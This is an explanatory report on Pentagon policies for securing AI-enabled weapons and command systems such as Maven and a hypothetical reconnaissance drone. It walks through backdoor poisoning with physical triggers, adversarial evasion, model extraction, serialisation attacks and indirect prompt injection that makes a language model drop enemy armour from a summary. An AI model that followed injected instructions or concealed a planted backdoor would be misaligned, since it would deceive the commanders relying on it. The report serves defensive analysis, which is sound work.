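# Defence policies for securing AI-enabled weapons and command systems against cyberattack

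## AI-enabled weapons and command systems, and how they can be attacked

Armed forces now use software that has learned from examples how to find vehicles in drone video, sort intelligence reports or suggest targets. Defence ministries write security rules to stop an enemy from deceiving, corrupting, stealing or disabling that software, and to limit the harm when an enemy succeeds. The rules cover approval before use, contractors' duties, testing, network protection, maintenance and incident response. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) has published the most detailed set.

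Engineers call the learned component a model. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often millions or billions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model's answers fit the examples. Securing a model differs from securing other software mainly because nobody writes these numbers by hand.

An AI-enabled weapon uses a model for tasks such as finding, identifying or tracking targets. Examples include the cheap, semi-autonomous drones that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, are reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East. A command system is the software and networks that commanders use to receive information, plan and give orders. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It takes in data from satellites, radars, drones and intelligence reports and, according to GovCon Wire, identifies military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles.

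Maven began in 2017 with a much narrower job, which CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* describes as partly automating the detection and classification of objects in drone video. By September 2026 it had over 100,000 users, about twice as many as in January, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The same article reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the same official says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. This is convenient for users, but one successful intrusion could now reach work that used to be spread across several systems.

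The damage a corrupted answer does depends on how people use it. A former senior defence official, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), called a platform for sharing information and a platform for command "two fundamentally different things", and thought Maven could move from one towards the other. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.) When a tool only proposes targets for people to review, they have a chance to catch a false one, but that chance shrinks if staff direct strikes from the tool itself.

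### A drone and the path of its report

A hypothetical example helps locate the weak points. A small, unarmed reconnaissance drone flies over a front line. Its camera feeds an onboard model that identifies types of vehicle, such as tanks, lorries and ambulances. A contractor made this model by taking a general image model from a public repository and training it further on labelled aerial photographs. When the model finds a vehicle, the drone radios the type, position and a confidence score to a ground station, which is a laptop with an operator. The ground station passes the report to a command system, where a language model condenses hundreds of such reports, along with intercepted messages and other text, into a page for the brigade's staff, who may order an artillery strike based on it. An armed drone would have much the same parts and weaknesses.

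An enemy can attack an AI-enabled weapon or command system through the training data, the supplier, the stored weights, the software libraries, the sensor input, the radio link, the ground station or the language model. Some of these attacks require knowledge of machine learning, while others are jamming or ordinary hacking.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard vocabulary for attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy as AI 100-2, and following it is voluntary. It excludes attacks on the surrounding computers, which older cybersecurity taxonomies cover. It classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen, the attacker's goal, what the attacker controls and what the attacker knows. The goal may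 be to make the system unavailable, make it wrong, extract secrets from it or, with generative models, get round restrictions on its use. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while in a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about its insides and can at most submit inputs and read the answers.

### Attacks before take-off

**Training data.** Data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which a model learns. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and testers usually notice the drop in accuracy. A backdoor is much harder to spot. In the first demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained model handled clean images normally but gave the chosen label whenever the patch appeared. An enemy could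 attack the drone by slipping photographs of tanks with a particular roof marking, labelled "lorry", into its training data, and later painting that marking on real tanks. Physical triggers work, at least at close range. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings.

They also call poisoning difficult in practice, since the attacker needs some control over training. Their documented cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders supplied. The drone is probably most exposed in the same way. If its makers retrain the model on new battlefield footage, the enemy decides which vehicles drive past the camera and what they look like. The enemy would not control the labels, which analysts add afterwards. "Clean-label" poisoning does not require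 that control, but it typically needs more poisoned samples.

The contractor that supplies a model, or whoever published the model the contractor started with, can plant a backdoor directly in the model, which NIST calls model poisoning. Researchers have built backdoors that survive further training on clean data, so an honest contractor who trains a published model further would not necessarily remove a backdoor already in it.

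A model file that arrives by the same route can also carry ordinary hostile code alongside its weights, because some common storage formats, including Python's "pickle", let a file run program instructions when a computer opens it. Scanners can catch some of this code, but they will not recognise a backdoor that exists only as a pattern in the weights. Buyers may also be unable to inspect a system closely. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has access to the data it needs to check the proprietary systems it buys.

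Anyone who can write to the server or memory card that holds an AI model's weights can tamper with them. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers used a finished network to work out a good trigger, then retrained the network on outside data to respond to it. A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes) exposes tampering after the contractor has sealed the file, but it doesn't protect against a contractor who seals a bad file.

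An enemy can also benefit from reading a model's weights. Model extraction means recovering a model's design or weights by submitting inputs and studying the outputs, or by measuring physical signals such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Queries alone generally can't produce an exact copy, but an approximate one can be good enough, because extraction is often a step towards preparing white-box attacks, which the enemy can develop on the copy without time pressure. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy the model directly, unless the drone's makers encrypted the file and kept the key out of reach.

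The model runs on software libraries, which are packages of code written by other people. Many are free and open to contributions from anyone. A flaw in the library that decodes camera images could give an attacker control of the drone's computer without any knowledge of the model. A subtler attack is to tamper with the training code. The "Dropout Attack" manipulates the randomness that training relies on to lower the model's accuracy on classes the attacker picks.

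### Attacks in flight

**Sensor input.** An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer. In the classic version, the attacker takes an image *x* and searches for the smallest change *δ* that makes the model *f* return a chosen wrong class *t*:

minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

Here ‖*δ*‖₂ measures the size of the change across all pixels, which can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which direction to change each pixel. An attacker without them can query the model, typically fewer than 1,000 times with recent methods, or train a substitute model, alter an image to fool it, and use that image against the real target. Images made this way often fool the target too, apparently because different models learn overlapping boundaries between classes.

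An enemy trying to fool a drone cannot edit the pixels in its images, however, and has to alter the vehicle the drone is looking at. Researchers have fooled a road sign classifier with black and white stickers. A detector is harder to fool because it must first locate objects in a scene, and a painted pattern has to keep working as distance, angle, light and camera quality vary. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern over many simulated views at once. Many published attacks have worked only in research settings, and success against a road sign is limited evidence that an attack would work for a moving tank seen from a kilometre up.

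Real attackers may skip optimisation altogether. One study cited in the NIST taxonomy examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently, and found 100 adversarial examples that attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. The military counterparts would be netting, mud and decoys, and a drone unit should probably expect these before optimised attacks.

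**Radio link and ground station.** Jamming stops the drone's reports from arriving. If the link lacks proper encryption and authentication, an enemy can also forge reports or replay old ones, for example to make the command system register tanks that do not exist. The ground station can be broken into like any other computer, through its passwords, its network ports or an attachment that the operator opens. An intruder there could edit reports, swap the model file before the next flight, or use the connection to move into the command system. These attacks do not depend on how the model learned, and NIST's taxonomy does not cover them.

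**The language model.** Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. It works because the model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text. The enemy doesn't need an account on the command system, only a way to get a document to the model. For instance, the enemy could send a message that it expects the brigade to intercept, containing an instruction to leave out any armour north of the river. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and report demonstrations in which it made systems summarise sources wrongly or suppress some of them. Attackers have hidden the text in parts of a document that people do not see, and a single crafted document has been enough to steer a system that looks up its answers in a database.

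The staff officer who reads the page would see no obvious sign that anything was missing. The danger grows if the model can also act. Defense Opinion's *Focus Needed on Security of U.S. Artificial Intelligence Systems* notes that defence agencies have started to use agents, meaning AI that plans and takes steps towards a goal by itself, in programmes such as Thunderforge. An injected instruction could then make the agent run code or send data out, as well as spoil a summary. Since current defences do not stop every injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the system to assume that some will succeed, for example by splitting the work between models with different permissions.

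### Why a patch does not remove a learned weakness

Programmers can repair ordinary flaws in the drone's libraries, radio and ground station by finding the faulty lines of code, rewriting them and sending the new version to every machine. This method fails against the paint pattern that makes the drone classify tanks as lorries, because no line of code is at fault. The error lies in how all the weights together divide images into classes, and an adjustment that fixes one case can spoil others. Nor can an inspector find mistakes by reading through the weights, as people do with open-source code.

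The closest equivalent to a software patch is more training. Developers can create deceptive images, label them correctly and train the model on them, which makes it harder to fool but usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. Defences against evasion have also often failed once attackers adapted. Deleting poisoned photographs from the archive does not change a model that has already learned from them. Removing their influence completely requires retraining, either from scratch or from a version saved before the model learned from them. Faster approximate methods exist, but they offer weaker guarantees.

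Developers can often remove a backdoor by pruning or retraining the model, but they have to find it first. According to one result in the NIST taxonomy, defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from naturally occurring features of the data without making assumptions about the attack. Retraining also produces a new model that may perform differently on other kinds of vehicle, so someone has to test it again before it flies. The new model may share the old weakness, because deceptive patterns readily carry over from one model to another.

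### What AI has changed for the attacker

AI is a tool for attackers as well as a target. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment that the US Congress's audit office released on 20 November, finds that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks. It makes phishing messages and faked media more convincing and lets attackers run more attacks, faster. Attackers are also beginning to use agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

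GAO gives two cases from 2026, both drawn from industry reporting. In February an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with stolen passwords, and got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In June investigators described a laboratory in which AI agents collected new attack techniques from published security research, tried malicious code against different security products and reported which versions escaped detection. Neither case involved a weapon. Basic precautions would have stopped the February attack, which is somewhat reassuring. The June case is more troubling for defenders because it automates trial and error that used to take skilled staff. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reports that, also in June, an international alliance of intelligence agencies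 warned that models able to overwhelm governments' defences were months away.

For the drone, this mostly raises the danger at the conventional points of attack, which are the contractor's office, the libraries and the ground station. An intruder can also reach the training data and the weights from these places, so easier hacking makes poisoning and tampering easier too. Attacks on language models have also become easier, because one model can write hostile prompts while another scores the results, with no person refining them.

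AI also helps defenders. GAO reports that generative AI can find vulnerabilities in source code and quickly sift large amounts of network data, but that it also gives attackers more targets and that no widely accepted criteria exist for judging its offensive or defensive abilities. GAO's 16 policy options include a rule-based or manual fallback for critical security functions, and human authorisation for consequential actions that an AI security tool initiates.

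### Who does what in the Pentagon

The Chief Information Officer sets the Pentagon's security rules, including those for authorisation to operate, the formal decision that a system's security risk is acceptable. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads on AI and runs Maven's programme office. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of finished weapons with real users and simulated enemy action. Cyber Command defends military networks and responds to attacks on them, largely through its Cyber Defense Command. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), this is the first year Cyber Command has had money set aside for AI programmes.

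Separate cybersecurity service providers across the Pentagon do much of the daily monitoring. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon examine whether merging some of them would save money, and the Pentagon agreed to do so by 30 September 2026.

Responsibility for a system can move between offices. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it its own budget line. His memo moved management of the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office. It gave the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering the role of authorising official, the person who accepts the security risk and answers for it. When DefenseScoop asked how this handover differed from one in 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment, citing operations security.

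## How a system gets security approval to operate

Pentagon policy bars a system from use until an authorising official has signed an authorisation to operate. For a typical weapon, that official works in the service or agency that owns it. The official relies on evidence that the system's owner and security staff compile by following a procedure called the Risk Management Framework. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to apply the framework to AI. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor that regroups the framework's steps and aims to replace periodic paperwork with constant monitoring.

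### From rating the harm to signing the approval

The owner and the security staff start by listing what information the system will hold. They then give a rating of low, moderate or high to the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality (an enemy reads the information), integrity (an enemy alters it) or availability (it is missing when someone needs it). The reconnaissance drone described earlier might rate moderate for confidentiality, because an enemy who copies its model can rehearse attacks on the copy. Integrity would probably rate high, because a false report can lead artillery to fire on an ambulance. Availability might rate low if the brigade can launch another drone, and higher if it has no spares.

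These ratings can go out of date. The Department of Defense guide recommends reviewing them at least every time the official renews the approval, since an AI system's output may be more sensitive than its input. For example, a month of lorry sightings shows an enemy where the brigade has been looking, even though a single sighting is of little use.

The ratings determine a starting list of controls. A control is a safeguard, such as AC-6, "Least Privilege", which limits users and programs to the access they need. The Pentagon takes its controls from CNSSI 1253, a catalogue that a US government committee maintains for national security systems. Since October 2023, the Pentagon has required all its organisations to use the catalogue, even for systems that are not national security systems. The owner can tailor the list to the mission but must record each deviation in the system's security plan,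 where the authorising official will see it.

Engineers then put the controls in place and an assessor checks them. If a scan finds a weakness rated high or critical, administrators keep hardening the system. If the system uses AI, the developers must then retest the model, because a change to the computer it runs on may affect how it performs. Weaknesses that nobody can fix in time go into a plan of action and milestones, a list that the security staff keep until they have closed every item.

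The authorising official reads the file and decides whether to approve the system. A system with gaps in its evidence, or one whose owner skipped steps, can get only a limited approval with conditions. The official may also approve a system with serious known weaknesses if the plan of action explains why and notes the remaining risk. An authorisation to operate therefore records that a named person knew about certain weaknesses and accepted them, but does not certify that the system is secure. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, argues in *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy* that an authorised system can be insecure and that a very secure system can lack authorisation. The article, published by the military communications association AFCEA, is about the framework's successor.

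After approval, the security staff must scan the system, install patches and review its controls at least once a year. The official can accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system only with a written justification and a formal exception to policy.

### What the Tailoring Guide adds for AI

The Pentagon issued the first version of the guide in July 2024 and the second in July 2025. The guide sorts threats by stage of the AI life cycle and lists controls for each stage. The threats it covers come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the non-profit MITRE compiles from real incidents and red-team demonstrations.

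The guide lists one broad threat at the design stage, an enemy who compromises the supply chain through hardware, data, software or the model itself. For development, it lists poisoning, unauthorised access to the training data, faulty configuration, and theft of training data to build a substitute model. It lists 23 threats to systems in use, including evasion, model extraction, denial of service, training that continues after deployment, and "chaff", junk data that an enemy sends to sway the system's output. At the monitoring stage, an enemy can flood the system with queries so that monitoring it becomes too expensive.

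The guide then lists controls in long tables, with one column for the model and one for what it calls the infrastructure layer, meaning the computers, storage and networks that host the model. The development table alone has well over a hundred controls. Some of them, such as PT-5, "Privacy Notice", have little relevance to photographs of tanks, which is one reason owners need some freedom to tailor the controls.

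Threats are only loosely matched to controls. All 23 threats to systems in use share one paragraph of general advice (configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring) and one table. Most of the controls in the table restrict who can reach the system or change it. These should help against someone who wants to steal or replace the model's weights, but not against an enemy who paints a tank to fool a drone, because that attack requires no access to the drone.

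The other main addition concerns the model, which does not need its own authorisation to operate, although its host does. The model instead goes through a procedure called Assess Only, in which the security staff assess it and add the results to the host's file. The results should cover the model's origin, training, modifications, scan results and test performance, and include a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of its code. The Pentagon describes the new controls for these assessments as the most significant change in the second version.

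This arrangement lets several hosts use one assessment of the same model and lets an owner replace a model without restarting the approval process. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation. Security staff must still check that the model brings no unacceptable risk, and the authorising official makes the final decision on whether the change is large enough to need a new authorisation.

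Since 8 September 2026, a further instruction has governed evidence about software written with AI help, which may include the code around a weapon's model. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers must treat such code as unverified, and that a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software, and include this record in its evidence package. This should give assessors more evidence to review, but nothing in Harper's account suggests that the instruction changes who makes the approval decision or how.

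### The drone goes for approval

The guide groups autonomous vehicles with weapons, so the drone's owner would take the aircraft and its onboard computer through the full framework, using a separate set of Pentagon security requirements for control systems. The vehicle-recognition model would go through Assess Only. An armed version of the drone would also have to satisfy Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

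The owner next draws a boundary around what the approval covers. Suppose it includes the drone and the ground station but not the brigade's command system, which has its own authorisation. The two owners then need a written agreement on how the systems connect and what they exchange. According to the guide, without this agreement the people defending the command system could mistake the AI's activity for an attack.

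The table below shows how some of the guide's controls might apply to the weak points inside the boundary. The guide supplies the control names but not the applications, which are illustrative.

| Weak point | Controls in the guide | What the drone's makers or users might do |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | CM-5(4) Dual Authorization; AU-10 Non-Repudiation | Require a second person to approve changes to the labelled photographs, and keep proof of who made them |
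| Published model that the contractor started from | SR-4 Provenance; SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews | Record where the model came from and investigate its publisher |
| Stored weights | SI-7(1) Integrity Checks; SC-28(1) Cryptographic Protection | Compare the file's hash before use, and encrypt the copy on the drone |
| Software libraries | SA-11(1) Static Code Analysis; RA-5 Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Examine the image-decoding code and scan it for known flaws |
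| Radio link | IA-3 Device Identification and Authentication; SC-13 Cryptographic Protection | Accept reports only from drones that prove their identity, over an encrypted link |
| Ground station | IA-2 Identification and Authentication; SC-41 Port and I/O Device Access | Require each operator to log in, and disable unused ports |
| Camera input | SI-10 Information Input Validation; SC-24 Fail in Known State | Reject corrupted images, and return to a safe setting after a failure |

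The last row is the weakest. Input validation was designed to catch malformed data, so it would accept a photograph of a painted tank, which is a valid image. A vulnerability scan would not help either, because the flaw is not in the code.

The guide gives the owner some means of finding out whether the model can be fooled. It lists CA-8, "Penetration Testing", among the development controls for models, and says that AI needs testing in a realistic environment with enemy action. Whether anyone tries to fool this particular model depends on the controls the owner selects and on the test plan. The authorising official may not insist on such a test, since the guide says that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although they should take performance figures into account. An evasion attack is a security problem that looks like a performance problem, so the security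 staff and the testers could each reasonably assume that the other is responsible for testing for it.

In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, identifies the same gap across the Pentagon. He argues that security rules and operational testing run separately, so a model could pass its operational tests and still be easy for an enemy to defeat. He calls this the most urgent integration problem for the Pentagon's AI buyers and proposes making adversarial testing a compulsory stage.

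Once the security staff have added the model's results to the drone's file, an assessor reviews the complete file and sends it to the authorising official, who will probably approve the drone with conditions. For example, the plan of action might state that nobody has tested the model against painted vehicles in snow, and the official might require an analyst to confirm every vehicle in the imagery until someone has. If the Navy then wanted the drone, it could reuse the Army's evidence under a practice called reciprocity, but its own official would have to decide whether that evidence suited operations at sea. Even within the Army, the approval might not cover every use. According to Courtney, an AI system that the Army has approved for its main network needs a separate assessment for each setting in the field.

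### Advice, local risk tolerance and systems already in use

The guide describes its content as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets those involved select the controls they find appropriate and feasible. An owner could therefore omit penetration testing of the drone's model without breaking any rule in the guide. The defence of this approach is that the guide supplements binding policy. Every system still needs an assessment and an authorisation, and owners may not skip steps and must document what they leave out. Voluntary guidance is also easier to revise as attacks change from year to year.

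This is a reasonable answer for conventional controls, because the binding catalogue already contains them. It works less well for attacks specific to machine learning. The catalogue doesn't specify how many deceptive images a vehicle detector should withstand, and according to the guide, there is no "one-size-fits-all answer" to how much security evidence is enough, so even a strict official has no agreed threshold to apply.

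Each Pentagon organisation also sets its own risk tolerance for AI, within the limits of general policy. A commander who badly needs reconnaissance may sensibly accept a risk that a payroll office should refuse. But other organisations may bear that risk too. If the Army approves a drone with a weak radio link, forged sightings can enter a command system that the Air Force also uses. The agreement between the two systems' owners gives the Air Force some protection, but only if its staff know how the Army reached its decision and can refuse the connection. Reciprocity makes this more important, because a second organisation may inherit conclusions based on a risk tolerance it does not share.

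The guide does not apply retroactively, so read strictly it exempts any AI-enabled weapon already in service when it came out. However, the Pentagon advises organisations to use the guide when they upgrade a system, where feasible, and during the yearly review of controls. Since approved systems must have that review, the guide could reach most of them within a year or so. But the advice is worded as "should", so organisations are not required to follow it. Some of the guide's controls, such as tracking the provenance of training data, are also easy to apply during development but close to impossible to add later if nobody kept records.

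### Section 1512 of the 2026 NDAA

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide policy for the cybersecurity and governance of AI systems, including the models in national defence applications. The law took effect on 18 December 2025 and set a 180-day deadline, so the policy was due on 16 June 2026.

The policy must cover protection against threats specific to AI, and the section names seven:

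- model serialisation attacks, which hide hostile code in the file that stores a model
- model tampering
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction
- jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions
- supply chain attacks

It must also set out security measures for a system's whole life, adopt industry-recognised frameworks, and include standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring. It must require training so that staff can recognise weaknesses specific to AI. A neighbouring provision, section 1513, covers the Pentagon's requirements for its suppliers.

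The list of threats in section 1512 fits a language model in a command system better than it fits the drone, since it names prompt injection and jailbreaks but neither evasion nor data poisoning. Courtney's paper and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) both include poisoning in their summaries of the section, but the enacted text does not. The law may still cover both attacks, because the word "including" leaves the list open and the required standards must protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". But a drafter who works only from the named threats could still produce a policy that complies with the law without addressing evasion attacks such as painted tanks.

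The section also orders a review of how well existing practices work across the Pentagon, with a report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps and cover the risks of AI software that staff use with or without permission, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern. It must also consider what commercial security tools could offer and list any further powers or money the Pentagon needs to carry out the policy. The review would be the first department-wide test of whether the discretion in the Tailoring Guide has produced good security or just made it inconsistent.

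Both deadlines have passed, and it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met either. Harper's article on the software instruction, published two weeks after the second deadline, mentions neither document, but this is weak evidence that the deadlines were missed because the article has a narrower subject. The law does not require the Pentagon to publish the policy, and the report goes to the committees rather than the public, so either document could exist without outsiders having seen it. Either way, without a published policy, the advisory guide is the most detailed public statement contractors and independent researchers have of how the Pentagon expects its staff to secure an AI system for approval.

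Congress set the report's deadline 76 days after the policy's, so a report delivered on time would mostly have described practice under the old guidance. It could show what the policy needed to correct but would provide little evidence of whether the corrections had worked.

### The successor to the Risk Management Framework

The Pentagon was already changing the wider process when Congress passed the 2026 law. On 24 September 2025 it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The Department of War (2025) said the old framework relied too heavily on "static checklists and manual processes" that neglected operational needs and the ability to survive a cyberattack. It said these faults had left systems vulnerable to sophisticated enemies and delayed new equipment.

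A one-page diagram, the DOD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, shows how the five new phases correspond to the old steps.

| New phase | Old steps | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorise, select | The owner, engineers and a cybersecurity service provider form a team and choose requirements |
| Build | Implement | Engineers put the requirements in place and begin to send data to a monitoring system |
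| Test | Assess | Testers run automated checks, fix weaknesses and, for high-risk systems, try to break in |
| Onboard | Authorise | The provider reviews the risk and the critical controls, then connects the system fully, or partly and in isolation |
| Operations | Monitor | Staff follow dashboards and alerts, and a watch officer can decide to disconnect a system |

The order of work has barely changed; the larger difference is what happens after approval. Under the old framework, an owner could get a system authorised and not think about security again until renewal. Under the new one, approval is meant to last only as long as live data shows that the system remains in good condition. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense*, Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, says the hardest part is getting people to stop thinking of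 "a three-year approval process" and treat security as a continuous state.

Constant monitoring suits a command system in a data centre, which is always connected and can record every login. It suits the drone less well, because a drone may spend weeks in storage and, over a front line, has a narrow radio link and may stay silent to avoid detection. The watch officer's power to disconnect a system could also endanger soldiers who depend on it at that moment. And the usual data on logins, patches and network traffic would not show that the model had begun to mistake tanks for lorries. Someone would have to compare the model's reports with what was on the ground. The Tailoring Guide, which predates the construct by two months, acknowledged that the Pentagon had yet to define criteria for giving AI systems continuous authorisation.

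It is unclear how far the Pentagon has put the construct into practice. AFCEA reported that in late November 2025 it consisted of a two-page outline and a graphic, because a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan and the funding. In March 2026 the Pentagon's new Chief Information Officer, Davies (2026), told a House subcommittee in *Transforming the Department of War's Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program* that her office was conducting a "bottom-up review" of its risk management and refining the authorisation process. She did not name the construct in her written statement, but she promised more automated monitoring and "risk reduction rather than paperwork creation", which are also the construct's aims. She said her office was still "focused on cybersecurity compliance as an output", six months after the Pentagon announced the construct to end that focus. The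 principles published with the construct, the DOD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets*, still include better training for "RMF practitioners", the people who run the old framework. Programmes most likely still follow the old steps, with more monitoring where they can afford it.

The specialists whom AFCEA interviewed, all from technology or defence companies, welcomed the aims but doubted the execution. LoGrande asked whether only the name had changed, since the old framework had been moving in the same direction and had lacked "teeth" and support from leaders. Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert said that leaders announce the end of checklists with every reform. He thought checklists return because each control needs a test, and each test needs a document to show that someone did it. Chris Usserman of Infoblox worried most about older equipment, such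 as the support systems that plug into a fighter jet or a drone, and thought that extending the construct to it would depend mainly on funding.

Smith's objection is hard to answer in full. Automation can collect evidence faster and more often, which would be an improvement, but it would not make the drone harder to fool if the checks were the wrong ones. Someone still has to decide what counts as evidence, and for AI that problem is unsolved.

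### The push for faster approval

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, treats approval chiefly as an obstacle. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth lists authorisations to operate, along with testing and certification, among the "blockers" that the Pentagon must eliminate. He tells staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The Chief Digital and AI Office is to work with the Chief Information Officer on rapid reciprocity, so that organisations quickly accept one another's approvals. The strategy sets a 30-day target for deploying new commercial models.

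Its strongest tool is a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. This could include much of the approval process, because the Risk Management Framework was established by the Pentagon's own Instruction 8510.01. The board cannot cancel federal agencies' separate duty, set by Congress, to protect their information systems, but much of the detail about controls, evidence and reviews appears open to waiver. The same may be true of individual requirements in the section 1512 policy, since the law orders the Pentagon to have and implement a policy but does not specify most of its content.

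A further concern is that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering chairs the board, while the same under secretary's office is the authorising official for Maven, the Pentagon's most widely used AI command system. That office must both clear obstacles to rapid deployment and decide whether Maven is safe enough to run. An official can do both conscientiously, but the usual reason for having a separate authorising official is so that they can refuse approval without failing at another part of their job.

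Officials reply that slow paperwork is a security weakness, and the argument has merit. While a fix waits months for approval, the flaw it would close stays open. A file that was accurate when the official signed it is of little use two years later, and paperwork takes staff away from looking for intruders. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, took a similar view at a March 2026 hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations*, 2026). He called the slow process for buying, certifying and fielding software a "strategic liability", and added that "speed without security is not an improvement".

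The public evidence for the officials' claim is thin. The September 2025 announcement cites no intrusion that slow approval caused or prolonged. Courtney says authorisation usually takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force, but he cites no data for the figure, and a long wait does not by itself show harm. The officials' argument is a good case for approving patches quickly and checking systems continuously, but a much weaker one for waiving a check on a new model, because the new model is not fixing an existing flaw. If the Pentagon removes reviews before the monitoring that should replace them is working, it will have neither for a time.

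Outsiders will struggle to tell whether this is happening. At the same hearing Senator Jacky Rosen, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that the Pentagon had not been "particularly timely or forthcoming" with information, and spoke of a "trust deficit". A public count of the requirements the board has waived, even without the names of the systems, would make the risk easier to judge.

Congress has also put some pressure on officials to decide faster. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1521 of the 2026 NDAA sets mandatory timelines for authorising officials who handle cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications. This could affect a command system that runs in the cloud, but it would not speed up approval of a drone's onboard computer. A deadline is also a more cautious remedy than a waiver, because it limits how long the decision takes without reducing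 the documentation required.

Courtney considers the Barrier Removal Board too reactive because it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. He would prefer a standing joint board that matches the depth of review to the danger. Chatbots and other office tools would go through automated certification in 72 hours. Analysis and maintenance aids that one service had certified would get a 15-day review before another service used them. Autonomous weapons, targeting and combat systems would have to pass the full process. The approach is sensible, but the drone shows that it would lead to disputes over how to classify systems. The drone's owner would have good reason to call it an analysis aid, since it is an unarmed reconnaissance tool and looks like one, but its reports lead to artillery strikes, which makes it part of targeting.

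Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would apply a similar idea to a narrower field. It shares its number with the 2026 provision but has a different purpose. The May 2026 subcommittee draft would have the Chief Digital and AI Office create a framework for rapidly deploying new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms. Approval would be faster because systems could reuse earlier evidence and inherit controls from their host platform. The framework would also include adversarial testing, supply chain checks and a register of each system's version and security status. It would have to follow existing testing rules and fit the policy that the 2026 law requires.

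The definition of a shared platform excludes anything that serves a single programme or mission, so the drone would stay with the ordinary process. Maven is harder to classify because it is a single programme that many parts of the Pentagon use. Except in its measurements, the draft pairs speed with security more carefully than the January strategy does. It requires measurements of the time needed to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system, and yearly reports to Congress on progress towards rapid deployment. It does not require the office to count the weaknesses that its reviews find or miss.

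## Security rules for contractors and model suppliers

Companies usually build the systems that authorising officials assess. The Pentagon buys or rents most of its models, and the supplier often runs the computers that host them. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their most advanced AI on its classified networks. But of the roughly 200,000 companies that the Pentagon relies on, about three-quarters are small businesses, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

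The company that trained the reconnaissance drone's model probably kept the labelled photographs, training code and weights on its own computers for months before the Army received anything. An intruder who poisoned the photographs or copied the weights during that time could defeat the drone before it was delivered. Security approval is a weak defence against this because it covers the drone and its ground station but not the contractor's office, and the assessor relies heavily on the contractor's records. The Pentagon can impose rules on the office only by writing them into the contract.

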